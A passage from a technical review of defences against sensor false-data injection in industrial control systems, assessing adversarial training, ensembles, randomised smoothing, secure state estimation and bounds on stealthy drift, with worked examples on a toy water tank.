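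A false diagnosis can do harm even when there is no attack. In DeLorean's simulated missions, a wind of 15 kilometres an hour made the detectors raise false alarms. Diagnosis methods based on three existing detectors wrongly identified a sensor as the cause in 15% to 20% of missions, and the needless recoveries delayed the missions by more than 10% on average. DeLorean made this mistake in 5% of missions, with a delay of about 1%. Each method was tested in only 20 missions, so DeLorean was wrong in one mission and the others in three or four. In Chameleon's tests, replacing healthy software put vehicles an average of 5.4 metres off target.

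The opposite mistake is to dismiss an attack as noise. UnRocker, one of the older systems in the SpecGuard comparison, ignores brief disturbances in the readings. It completed about 46% of missions when the false readings were obvious, but only 17% when the attacker kept them small enough to evade detection.

How certain a system should be before it treats a problem as an attack depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability of an attack, it should do so when

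$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{missed}}}$$

Suppose that shutting down the toy tank's network costs $10,000 if the alarm turns out to come from a fault, and mistaking an attack for a fault costs $490,000. The utility should then shut down the network if the probability of an attack is above 2%. If only one alarm in 200 comes from an attack, the utility should normally send a technician instead. Evidence about four times as likely in an attack as in a fault would change the decision. Two unrelated sensors on the same PLC freezing in the same minute might be enough.

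*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses similar reasoning. Its system keeps updating the probability that each sensor is under attack, disables only the suspect ones and probes a sensor when the evidence is inconclusive. In the toy tank, the controller could run the pump for a few minutes and check whether the level reading rises. If it does not, the controller should stop using the sensor, although this test cannot distinguish dirt from an intruder. The controller could safely switch to another level sensor on the same PLC after a fault, but after an intrusion that sensor's readings may be false too.

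## Training and designing detectors to resist manipulation

A recovery system acts only after an alarm, so it needs a detector that can still raise the alarm when an intruder falsifies the readings. Researchers have tried to build such detectors by training them on manipulated data and by designing them to be less sensitive to manipulation. Most of these defences look good in their first tests, but how convincing those results are depends on the attacker used in the test.

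### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters *θ* that make the loss *J* small on recorded examples. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017, makes the loss small on the worst manipulated version of each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a set of readings, *y* is its correct label, Δ is the set of falsifications the designer expects an attacker to be able to make, and 𝔼 is the average over the training examples. The inner maximisation simulates the attacker by finding the falsification *δ* that most harms the current model. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the falsified readings correctly. Training repeats these two steps many times.

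Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so the software approximates the solution with a few gradient steps. Each one takes about as long as a step of ordinary training, so using ten per example makes training take roughly eleven times as long.

Suppose the toy tank's detector flags any residual above a threshold. Normal residuals reach 0.5 centimetres, and a frozen level sensor produces a residual of 1. If an intruder can shift any residual by 0.2, he can raise a normal one to 0.7 or lower the frozen sensor's to 0.8, and a threshold of 0.75 still classifies both correctly. If he can shift residuals by 0.3, the normal one reaches 0.8 and the frozen sensor's falls to 0.7, so no threshold can classify both correctly. Adversarial training can find a robust boundary only if one exists. When Δ is too large, the model has to fit contradictory examples and gets worse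 on clean data.

Adaptive adversarial training avoids some of this by giving each example its own limit. The software raises the limit while the model still classifies the manipulated example correctly, and lowers it otherwise. The frozen sensor might get a limit of 0.2 centimetres, while an attack with a residual of 3 centimetres might get a limit of 1 centimetre. But the attacks closest to normal operation, which a careful intruder would choose, get the least protection.

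### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A hardened detector usually resists the attack it trained on. Adaptive testing is stricter because the tester designs a new attack against the defended model, assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The attacker may still not know secrets that the operator changes regularly, such as the line settings in a moving-target defence.

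Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, shows why this matters. A classifier turns its raw scores *z* into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Engineers train one network at a high temperature, then train a second on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. In operation they set *T* to 1.

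Suppose a detector trained at a temperature of 100 assigns a probability of 0.73 that some readings are an attack. This requires a gap of about 100 between the raw scores for "attack" and "normal". At a temperature of 1, the same gap gives a probability that differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁴⁴, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so it gives the fast gradient sign method no direction in which to change the readings.

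Distillation had hardly moved the boundary between the two classes, however. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner aimed their attacks at the raw scores, whose gradients do not vanish, and fooled distilled networks about as reliably as undefended ones. Researchers call this false protection gradient masking. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) notes that designers of network detectors often avoid such defences because adaptive attacks defeat them.

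Testing a defended model directly rarely takes a prohibitive amount of computing time. Running all the attacks on the slowest detector that Ghosh and colleagues benchmarked, a support vector machine, took about two and a half days on one workstation. A decision tree on the much smaller BATADAL dataset took 34 seconds. Designing a new attack for each defence is harder, because somebody has to understand the defence well enough to find its weak point.

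### Detectors with no attack class

Standard adversarial training does not apply to an autoencoder that trains only on normal data, because the min-max formula needs a correct label for every example and the autoencoder has no attack class. Engineers therefore can't show it a falsified attack and train it to raise an alarm. Erba and colleagues point out that most research on evasion targets classifiers, whereas someone attacking an autoencoder has to reduce a reconstruction error.

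Engineers can still manipulate normal readings and train the detector to accept them. This makes it harder for an attacker to flood the operators with false alarms, but easier to conceal an attack. Suppose the tank's largest normal residual is 0.5 centimetres and the engineers set the threshold at 1.2 times that, or 0.6. To tolerate shifts of 0.2, they would raise the threshold to 1.2 × (0.5 + 0.2), or 0.84. An intruder who lowers the frozen sensor's residual from 1 to 0.8 would exceed the old threshold but not the new one.

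Engineers can also adapt the method by adding generated attacks, labeled as attacks, to training data that otherwise holds only normal records. The resulting detector is fully or partly supervised, so it may share the weakness that Kus and colleagues found in supervised classifiers, which often missed kinds of attack absent from their training data.

### Mixed results from adversarial training

Ghosh and colleagues applied adversarial training to two classifiers with labelled data. They attacked each hardened model by querying it directly, which makes this one of the fairer tests of the method. The table gives the results, with the last column calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

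| Detector | Adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | Attack readings caught | Normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (BATADAL) | No | 0.002 | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| Decision tree (BATADAL) | Yes | 0.263 | 37% | 75% |
| Naive Bayes (SWaT) | No | 0.502 | 0% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes (SWaT) | Yes | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The decision tree improved on both counts but was still useless in practice because it flagged three-quarters of the normal readings. An unhardened nearest-neighbour detector also caught 37% of the manipulated attack readings, but it flagged almost all the normal ones. It is unclear how much hardening worsened the tree's performance on unmanipulated data, because its accuracy and recall imply that it flagged 32% of the normal readings, while its precision and recall imply 51%.

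Naive Bayes missed every manipulated attack reading with or without adversarial training, and the training more than doubled its false alarms. One possible reason is that this classifier describes each class by the average and spread of each feature, so it cannot fit its boundary around individual manipulated examples as a decision tree can. But its scores on clean data were the same to four decimal places before and after training, so the training seems to have changed little there. The paper doesn't explain why the false alarms increased.

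In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) report a much better result, 95% accuracy on attack data "not used during training". They generated their training examples with the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA). This method ranks the readings by how strongly a change in each would push a classifier towards the wrong answer, changes the top-ranked one slightly, and repeats. It alters only a few readings, as an intruder at one station would, but it does not keep them consistent with the physics of the plant.

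The team applied JSMA to the SWaT recording that contains the attacks and obtained 112,480 manipulated samples. They added these to the 410,400 readings from normal operation, trained three classifiers on the combined data, and tested them on the original attack recording.

| Classifier | Accuracy, worst and best | Attack readings caught, of 53,900 | Normal readings flagged, of 396,019 |
|---|---|---|---|
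| Gradient boosting | 0.95 and 0.95 | 33,664 and 34,060 | 0 and 0 |
| Single decision tree | 0.88 and 0.95 | 46 and 31,973 | 84 and 65 |
| Random forest | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The best classifier was gradient boosting, which builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It caught about 63% of the attack readings. The random forest caught none and still had an accuracy of 88%, because 88% of the readings are normal. The paper also reports a recall of 1.0 for the random forest, but this is the share of normal readings it classified as normal.

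The test attacks were new, as claimed, only in the sense that the classifiers had not trained on the original attack readings. They had trained on versions of those readings in which JSMA had changed a few values, so the training set probably contained near-copies of many test attacks. A better test would have withheld some of the SWaT attacks when generating the samples.

Mustafa and colleagues also report no results for the trained classifiers on readings manipulated to fool them, so the classifiers' resistance to manipulation is untested. Their experiment does show that a classifier can be trained on generated attacks instead of real ones, and that gradient boosting raised no false alarm in 110 hours of normal readings.

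### Co-evolution in a digital twin

Engineers can train an attacker program alongside the detector instead of generating attacks with a fixed method. In *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) do this inside a digital twin of a chemical reactor. The twin combines physical equations with a neural network that corrects the equations' errors.

The attacker is a reinforcement-learning program with the reward

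$$R = w_1 \cdot \text{disruption} - w_2 \cdot \text{detection score}$$

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights. Disruption measures how far the process strays from its targets and safety limits. The detection score is the highest anomaly score that any of three detectors gives: a recurrent network, an autoencoder and an isolation forest. In each round, the attacker trains against the current detectors, and the detectors then train on the attacks it found. Half of each training batch is normal data, and 30% consists of new attacks, some altered with JSMA. The other 20% comes from earlier rounds, so that the detectors do not lose the ability to recognise old attacks.

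The two researchers report these results on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process:

| Attack | F1 before | F1 after | Detection time before | Detection time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed data | 0.73 | 0.93 | 450 s | 65 s |
| Attack found by the program | 0.65 | 0.89 | Over 1,200 s | 210 s |

The program found a two-stage attack that slowly changes one setting over 90 minutes, then suddenly changes two others. The original detectors often missed it, apparently because they lacked the long-term context to connect the stages. Finding such combinations may be the method's most useful result, since engineers could then correct the weakness in other ways, such as limiting how far the first setting may drift.

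The improvement in F1 is harder to interpret because, as Malikussaid and Sutiyo acknowledge, the detectors were mainly tested on attacks they had seen in training. They argue that the aim is a process that keeps finding and correcting weaknesses, and that scores on a fixed set of attacks matter less. That process could be tested adaptively by freezing the final detectors, training a new attacker against them from scratch and measuring how often it succeeds, but the paper reports no such test.

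They also conclude that the arms race itself caused most of the improvement, because F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.65 without it. But removing it also removed all training on the new attacks, so detectors trained once on a fixed collection of such attacks might have done just as well.

This attacker also works by changing valve and pump settings, so the experiment provides little evidence about falsified sensor readings, which only the replay test involves. The paper claims to have validated the method on SWaT as well, but gives no SWaT results.

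The digital twin takes the most work. Another type of plant would need new equations, and both the attacker and the detectors would have to be retrained. The attacker program is also dangerous, since it searches for damaging attacks on a realistic model of a plant. Malikussaid and Sutiyo want operators to confine it to an isolated simulation and stop it from targeting safety systems.

### Projecting readings back towards normal data

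Some designers change how a detector computes its score instead of adding attacks to its training data. An autoencoder's encoder, which compresses the readings into a short code, is slightly inaccurate for some readings, and an attacker can exploit those inaccuracies.

Suppose the toy tank has two level sensors, and the autoencoder compresses their readings into a single level. Both sensors report 3.00 metres, but the encoder produces 3.10, so the mean squared error is 0.01. An intruder then falsifies the readings to 3.05 and 3.25, for which the encoder happens to produce 3.15. The error is again 0.01, so the detector cannot distinguish the attack from normal operation.

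The Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE), designed by Goodge and colleagues, starts with the encoder's output as a first guess and adjusts this code step by step to minimize the reconstruction error. This moves the reconstructed readings to the closest point that the network has learned as normal. In the example, the normal readings now have an error of 0 and the falsified ones still have an error of 0.01, so a threshold between the two separates them. APAE also weights the sensors so that a few poorly reconstructed ones don't dominate the score.

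Ghosh and colleagues credit APAE with significantly better detection and robustness, but they did not include it in their benchmark, so it was not tested there against the query-based attack that defeated most of the fourteen detectors. An adaptive attacker would account for the projection and look for readings whose error stays small even after it is applied. Replaying old readings from every sensor would already meet that condition.

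The repeated adjustment also takes time at every reading. FID-GAN, a detector for cyber-physical systems that Ennaji and colleagues review, also scores readings by how well a network can reconstruct them from a code. It uses an encoder trained to find the code directly, which cut the detection delay to less than a fifth that of comparable methods. But relying on an encoder's single estimate brings back the kind of inaccuracy that APAE tries to remove.

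### Smoothing and feature selection

Smoothing removes rapid changes from the data before they reach the detector. In Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark, the network with the smoothing filter was one of the few detectors that still caught attacks, but it raised many false alarms. A symmetric filter over 101 readings also delays the signal by 50 readings, or 50 seconds on SWaT. That delay may be acceptable for a tank that takes hours to fill, but not for a drone.

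Rounding has a similar effect. If the tank's detector rounds every level to the nearest 10 centimetres, most shifts of 1 centimetre disappear. But a shift from 3.04 to 3.06 metres changes the rounded value by 10 centimetres, so an attacker who knows the rounding can turn a small shift into a larger one. Rounding also hides small genuine anomalies. Engineers can instead add random noise to the training data, so that the model learns to ignore small variations. Ennaji and colleagues report that the results vary between classifiers and datasets, and that the noise made detection worse on one set of network traffic.

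The benchmark's query-based attack was only partly adaptive to the filter. It used the defended network's outputs, but its designers did not tailor it to the filter's length. An attacker who knew that length could hold a false offset for longer than 101 readings.

Feature selection removes inputs that an attacker could exploit. For an alarm score that is a weighted sum of readings, with weights *w*, an attacker who can shift every reading by *ε* can move the score by at most

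$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

With 50 readings, weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and an *ε* of 0.05, this comes to 0.25. If an engineer keeps only 20 of the readings at the same weights, it falls to 0.10.

However, removing a reading may also remove a check on the others. The support vector machine that Erba and Tippenhauer tested, for example, lost its resistance to constant signals when the researchers removed some of its inputs. An engineer should therefore remove readings that add little information, but keep those that an intruder would also have to falsify to avoid detection. Testing the reduced detector only on clean data would not show whether it had become easier to fool.

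### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several detectors in the hope that some will catch the false readings that others miss. Suppose three detectors make independent mistakes, and each misses half of all manipulated attacks and flags 1% of normal readings.

| When the alarm sounds | Manipulated attacks missed | Normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector on its own | 50% | 1% |
| Any of the three flags the reading | 12.5% | 3% |
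| At least two of the three flag it | 50% | 0.03% |

Majority voting greatly reduces false alarms here but does not help against evasion. Raising an alarm whenever any one detector is triggered is much better at catching attacks but produces three times as many false alarms.

The 12.5% miss rate under the second rule depends on the detectors failing independently, which is a doubtful assumption. If false readings that evade one detector also evade each of the others 90% of the time, the rate rises to about 40%. Ghosh and colleagues measured high transfer rates, which suggests that real detectors often share weaknesses. The researchers recommend combining detectors that handle time differently, but their evidence for this is weak.

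In the co-evolution experiment, F1 on the program's own attack fell from 0.89 to 0.82 when the recurrent network was removed, and to 0.80 when the autoencoder was removed instead. The different types of detector evidently complement each other somewhat. But all three detectors received the same readings, so an attacker who controlled those readings could try to evade all of them at once.

Ennaji and colleagues describe a design for internet-connected devices that instead gives each classifier a different group of features. In a water network, engineers could form one group for each PLC. An intruder at one station would then control only one detector's data, and the other detectors could outvote it or raise the alarm themselves. But detectors often catch partial replay because one station's readings contradict its neighbours', and a detector confined to one station cannot make that comparison.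 The ensemble would need at least one more detector that compares stations.

Another design compares a detector trained on clean data with a copy hardened by adversarial training, on the theory that manipulated data will make them disagree. An adaptive attacker would look for data that both accept. Against such an attacker, any ensemble is just one detector with a more complicated rule, unless part of it uses data the attacker can't change. Kravchik and colleagues tested poisoning directly against a pair of detectors, but only with artificial signals. Chen and colleagues tested their voting detectors against an attacker who knew only an old version of the model.

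### Physical and medical knowledge in the training loss

A model can learn a relation from recorded data that holds only by coincidence. Designers can make this less likely by adding a penalty for breaking a known rule:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{rule}}$$

Here *L*_data is the ordinary training loss, *L*_rule grows when the model's answer contradicts the rule, and *λ* sets how much the rule counts.

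A hypothetical monitor for an insulin pump estimates the probability *p* that the patient is in danger. A doctor supplies the rule that delivering insulin is unsafe when blood glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre and falling. Whenever these conditions hold, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is 1.61 if *p* is 0.2 but only 0.11 if *p* is 0.9. The monitor therefore learns to warn wherever the rule applies, even if the patient's records contain few such episodes. Without the rule, it might warn at 65 but not at 67 because of an accident in the data, and an attacker could exploit the gap with a very small change to the glucose reading.

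The rule does not help if the attacker can change the glucose readings by a large amount. If he reports a steady 110 milligrams per deciliter while the true value is 65, the reported data do not meet the rule's conditions, so it gives the monitor no basis for a warning. A second glucose sensor or a finger-prick test would reveal more than any penalty in the training loss.

Islam and colleagues tested a power grid detector that checks data against the grid's equations. It caught most of the crude gradient-based attacks but missed most of the attacks that used a learned model of how power and voltage vary together. Even these stronger attacks were not a full adaptive test, because the attackers did not know the detector.

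Penalizing a model during training for breaking a rule is also weaker than checking the rule during operation. The model learns to satisfy the rule on the training data but may break it on readings unlike any it has seen. A separate check that runs alongside the model applies to every reading. However, if the rule is wrong, the check raises a false alarm every time the rule's conditions occur, whereas a trained model can learn to give the rule less weight.

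A detector can apply stricter rules if it takes context into account. Suppose the town drew 1.5 centimetres a minute from the tank by day and 0.5 by night. A detector that ignores the time of day has to accept both rates at any hour, so it could miss a leak of 1 centimetre a minute every night. A detector that uses the time of day would flag the leak. It would need enough records for each situation, or the first public holiday might set off an alarm. It would also need a clock that the intruder couldn't tamper with.

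### Misleading an attacker who probes the detector

Ennaji and colleagues designed Adaptive Feature Poisoning to protect network detectors from attackers who learn by trial and error. The defence adds random noise to the measurements of each network connection before the detector classifies it, so the attacker gets unreliable feedback. Despite its name, the defence does not involve corrupting the training data.

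The defence monitors indirect signs of probing, such as sudden changes in the detector's response time. When it finds one, it compares recent traffic with a baseline and sets the noise for each measurement *i* as

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\delta_i$$

where *δ* is the measurement's deviation from the baseline and *α* sets how strongly the defence reacts. The more an attacker varies a measurement, the more noise the defence adds to it. The noise added 6% or less to the detector's running time.

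The researchers tested this on recorded office-type network traffic with a random forest as the detector. No physical plant was involved.

| Attack | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Recall without the defence | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 0.852 | 0.891 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 0.255 | 0.615 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Search for the decision boundary | 0.170 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

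Recall fell in all three cases, so the detector caught fewer attacks with the defence than without it, although Ennaji and colleagues present the higher accuracy as a success. About 10.9% of the connections in the test data are attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.891, the same as the score for silent probing. The researchers warn that constant noise can make the detector classify every attack as harmless, and something like that may have happened here.

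According to the paper's table, the defence cut the share of harmless connections flagged under the transfer attack from 83% to about 36%. The text gives an accuracy of 89.1% for this case instead of 61.5%, which would imply far fewer false alarms. The boundary test used only 100 connections, apparently including fewer than 20 attacks, so a recall of 0.01 is impossible.

They also report an accuracy of 99.3% when the defence is active only at signs of probing, the same as the detector's accuracy with no attack. However, the defence altered only 100 of about 1.3 million connections in that test, so it could hardly have changed the accuracy.

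None of these attackers knew about the defence. An attacker who did could send the same traffic many times and rely on the most common verdict, which would cancel much of the noise, although the repetition might expose them. They could also deliberately vary a measurement so that the defence blurs it for the detector.

Adding noise to a detector's answers may not help when the detector monitors a physical process. The black-box attacker in Erba and colleagues' study never queried the detector, so the noise would not have affected the attack.

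## Guarantees on what an undetected attacker can do

A guarantee covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented, while even an adaptive test covers only the attacks that the testers try. For a plant, engineers can try to prove that such attacks will not change a model's verdict, that operators can still work out the plant's true state, or that hidden physical damage stays below a certain size. Proving one of these does not prove the others; for example, a detector's verdict may be wrong even if it is proven not to change.

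### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes a verdict stable against small changes in the data. The software adds random noise to the readings many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise is much larger than an attacker's change, the noisy copies look almost the same with or without that change, so the vote can shift only slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

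$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p_A* and *p_B* are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If *σ* is 0.1, *p_A* is 0.9 and *p_B* is 0.1, the radius *R* is 0.05 × 2.56, or 0.128. *R* is an L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the readings.

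Suppose a detector scales the toy tank's 5-metre range to run from 0 to 1. For a single level reading, a radius of 0.128 covers errors of up to 64 centimetres. If the detector processes 50 readings at a time, the radius applies to their combined change, so it covers a constant error of only 0.128/√50 of the range, or about 9 centimetres. An intruder who reports 3 metres when the level is 4.8 metres introduces an error of 1.8 metres, which exceeds both limits.

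More noise would not solve this. To cover a change across the sensor's whole range at the same probabilities, the noise would have to be 0.78, or nearly 4 metres of water, and no detector could recognise much in readings that noisy. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius, so a better proof would not help.

### Smoothed detectors on time series and network traffic

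*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) adapts smoothing to detectors that compare an anomaly score with a threshold. The software scores 1,000 noisy copies of a 50-reading window and uses the median score. If an attacker's change is as large as the noise level *σ*, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the scores before the change. When the 16th percentile is above the alarm threshold, no change of that size can suppress the alarm.

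They measure changes with dynamic time warping, a distance that matches each reading with one up to a few steps earlier or later, so a slight delay does not count as a large change. The table shows their results on a public water dataset.

| Detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing | Verdicts with a guarantee | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.5% | 0.189 |
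| COUTA | 0.515 | 0.598 | 95.2% | 0.070 |
| TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 99.1% | 0.120 |

The detector that was best before smoothing lost the most. All the F1 scores are point-adjusted, so they are probably too high.

A guarantee for 99% of verdicts covers wrong verdicts as well as correct ones. On a credit-card dataset, the smoothed COUTA had a guarantee for 99.9% of its verdicts but an F1 of 0.003. The radii are also small. Even the largest average radius in the table, 0.189, covers a constant error on one sensor only up to about a twentieth of the noise that smoothing adds. The radii may be overstated as well, because the formula that converts them to time warping appears to assume that an attacker puts any change that time shifts cannot explain into a single reading. An attacker who spreads that change over several readings could take the data outside the guaranteed range with a smaller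 total change.

A designer might get more from the noise by adding it only to data an attacker can alter. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, tested this on language models that classify network traffic. A remote attacker can choose the size of the packets he sends, but not the server's replies. With noise on every feature, the classifier declined to answer for up to 68% of the records in one dataset. Limiting the noise to features the attacker controls reduced this to 8%.

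Most of the improvement came from training the classifier on the kind of noise it would face in operation. When the comparison classifier had also trained with noise on every feature, the advantage shrank to 4–19 percentage points. Noise on randomly chosen features worked about as well. In a plant, engineers would also have to know in advance which station an intruder would enter.

### Dropping sensors instead of adding noise

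Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, address an attacker who changes a few inputs by any amount. Their software repeatedly picks a few inputs at random, hides the rest from the model and takes a vote over the answers. Most selections contain none of the false inputs, so the attacker cannot affect those votes. If the model receives *k* of *d* sensors at a time and the attacker controls *ρ* of them, the share of selections with at least one false sensor is

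$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

For one false sensor, Δ is *k*/*d*. The attacker can move the vote by at most Δ, so an answer is safe if its share of the vote on the true readings is above 0.5 + Δ. The table shows the share required in a plant with 50 sensors when the model receives five at a time.

| False sensors | Selections with a false sensor | Vote needed for a guarantee |
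|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 4 | 35% | 85% |
| 6 | 49% | 99% |
| 7 | 55% | Impossible |

The software should drop whole sensors instead of individual readings. A window might hold 60 readings from each of 50 sensors, one of which is false. If the software keeps a random tenth of the 3,000 readings, fewer than 1 selection in 500 avoids all 60 false ones. If it keeps five whole sensors, 9 in 10 selections avoid the false sensor. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) measured the same problem on images. When the attacker could rewrite a square of 25 pixels, dropping individual pixels left no guarantee for any colour image if the model kept 50 pixels or more.

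On images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi's method kept 45 of 784 pixels and classified about 97% of the images correctly. For more than half of the images, it guaranteed that changing any eight pixels would not change the answer. Later researchers found tighter guarantees, which *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) compares.

Sensor data may be a harder case, because a digit is visible across many pixels while a physical attack may affect only a few sensors. If each selection keeps five of 50 sensors, an anomaly has to be visible in at least nine of the 50 before 60% of the selections include an affected sensor. A utility could lower the share of votes needed to raise the alarm, but it would then get more false alarms.

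A model also has to work with very few sensors. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) tested event detectors trained to cope with missing channels. The best one had an AUC of 0.993 with four of eight channels missing, but 0.750 with seven missing. Keeping four of eight sensors makes Δ equal to 0.5, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee against one false sensor. Keeping just one lowers Δ to 0.125, but the model then can't detect contradictions between sensors.

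### Recovering the true state

Suppose three level sensors in the toy tank report 4.5, 3.0 and 4.5 metres. If at most one of them is false, the true level is 4.5 metres. If the tank had only two sensors, and they reported 4.5 and 3.0 metres, the operator would know that something was wrong but not which reading to trust.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, and later Shoukry and Tabuada, worked out the general rule for recovering a system's state when some sensors are false. A system is observable if its state can be calculated from a series of sensor readings and the equations of the process. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) explains that, for a linear system without noise, engineers can recover the exact state despite *q* false sensors if and only if the system remains observable after they remove any 2*q* sensors.

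The factor of two arises because two states could each explain the readings with a different set of *q* false sensors. All but at most 2*q* of the sensors then fit both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) states the condition in terms of error-correcting codes, which use the same kind of redundancy to repair damaged messages.

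A system can have many sensors and still fail the condition for even one false sensor. A tank with two level sensors and five flow meters fails it because, without the level sensors, the flow meters show only how the level changes, not what it is. If an intruder adds one metre to every reading from one level sensor from the start, both sensors' readings still rise and fall exactly as the flow meters predict, so the flow meters cannot show which sensor is false.

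Noise makes the recovered state approximate. If each uncompromised sensor is accurate to 2 centimetres, the median of three level readings is also accurate to 2 centimetres, whatever a single compromised sensor reports. The sensors should report to different PLCs, or one break-in could falsify all three readings.

The rule also requires accurate equations, which many plants with learned detectors lack, and it is laborious to check. To show by trying every case that 82 sensors tolerate any four false ones, engineers would have to test the system with each of about 36 billion sets of eight sensors removed. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) studies how to compute the smallest set of sensors whose loss makes a system unobservable.

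### Limiting hidden drift

Operators may not need to know the exact state if any hidden error is too small to do harm. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) consider an attacker who knows the detector completely and always stays just below its alarm threshold. Every detector has zero recall against this attacker, so recall can't be used to compare them. They therefore measure how far an undetected attacker can push the process per unit of time, and plot this against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation at the same rate of false alarms.

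For the cumulative-sum test, the limit follows from how the sum grows. Each step adds at least the residual minus the allowance *b*, and the sum cannot pass the threshold *τ* without an alarm. Over *N* steps, an undetected attacker is therefore limited to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} |r_t| \le \tau + N b$$

Suppose the toy tank gets a more accurate level sensor, an allowance of 0.2 centimetres a minute and a threshold of 5 centimetres. Over 600 minutes, the hidden drift is at most 5 + 600 × 0.2, or 125 centimetres. Halving the threshold would reduce this maximum by only 2.5 centimetres, while halving the allowance would reduce it by 60. A test that flags any single residual above 1 centimetre would permit a drift of 600 centimetres, more than the depth of the tank.

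A tighter allowance eventually causes false alarms. Suppose ordinary residuals average 0.1 centimetres but rise to 0.18 for two busy hours every morning. The table ignores random variation around these averages.

| Allowance (cm a minute) | Largest hidden drift in 600 minutes (cm) | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 125 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 77 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 53 | 7 or 8 |

The tank's rim is 100 centimetres above the level at which the PLC stops the pump, so a drift of 125 centimetres could make the tank overflow, but a drift of 95 centimetres could not. With an allowance of 0.15, an operator who measured the depth by hand every ten hours could rule out a hidden overflow.

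This conclusion depends on the equation describing the tank accurately. If the pump delivers 5% more water than the equation assumes, the true level can rise by up to another 60 centimetres in ten hours while the false readings still match the prediction. There is no bound if an intruder controls both the sensors and the actuators. Urbina and colleagues point out that the intruder can then report exactly what the detector expects while moving the plant to any state.

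They tested hidden attacks on a tank in the SWaT plant that would overflow if the reported level fell 30 centimetres behind the true one. A cumulative-sum test could prevent an overflow when set to give one false alarm about every 170 minutes, or about eight a day. The attacks averaged 40 minutes, so a longer one might still have succeeded. Testing each residual separately prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms.

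Controlling the water's acidity was harder, because the process is nonlinear and responds to the pump only after a delay. An attacker could bring the pH below 5, low enough to damage the plant's membranes, in a little over five minutes with the best of three models and in less than three minutes with the other two. The researchers computed these attacks by choosing the most harmful undetected reading at each step. Because of the delay, an attacker who planned ahead might do more damage, so the measured results are not strict upper limits on the harm.

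### Looking for blind spots in a learned detector

The bound on drift relies on a residual that measures the physical error directly. A learned detector's score usually mixes many readings, so the same score may allow a harmless error or a dangerous one. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, measure how little an attacker must disturb such a detector for each unit of harm. In simplified form, their score is

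$$\Gamma = \min_{b}\ \lVert J b \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad u^\top b = 1$$

Here *b* is the change the attacker makes to the readings of the sensors they control, *J* describes how strongly the detector's residuals respond to that change, and *u*ᵀ*b* is the harm it causes. Suppose a detector checks the difference between two level sensors, and the PLC uses their average. Lowering one reading by 2 centimetres changes the average by 1 centimetre and the difference by 2. Lowering both readings by 1 centimetre changes the average by the same amount but leaves the difference at zero, so Γ is zero and the detector has a blind spot.

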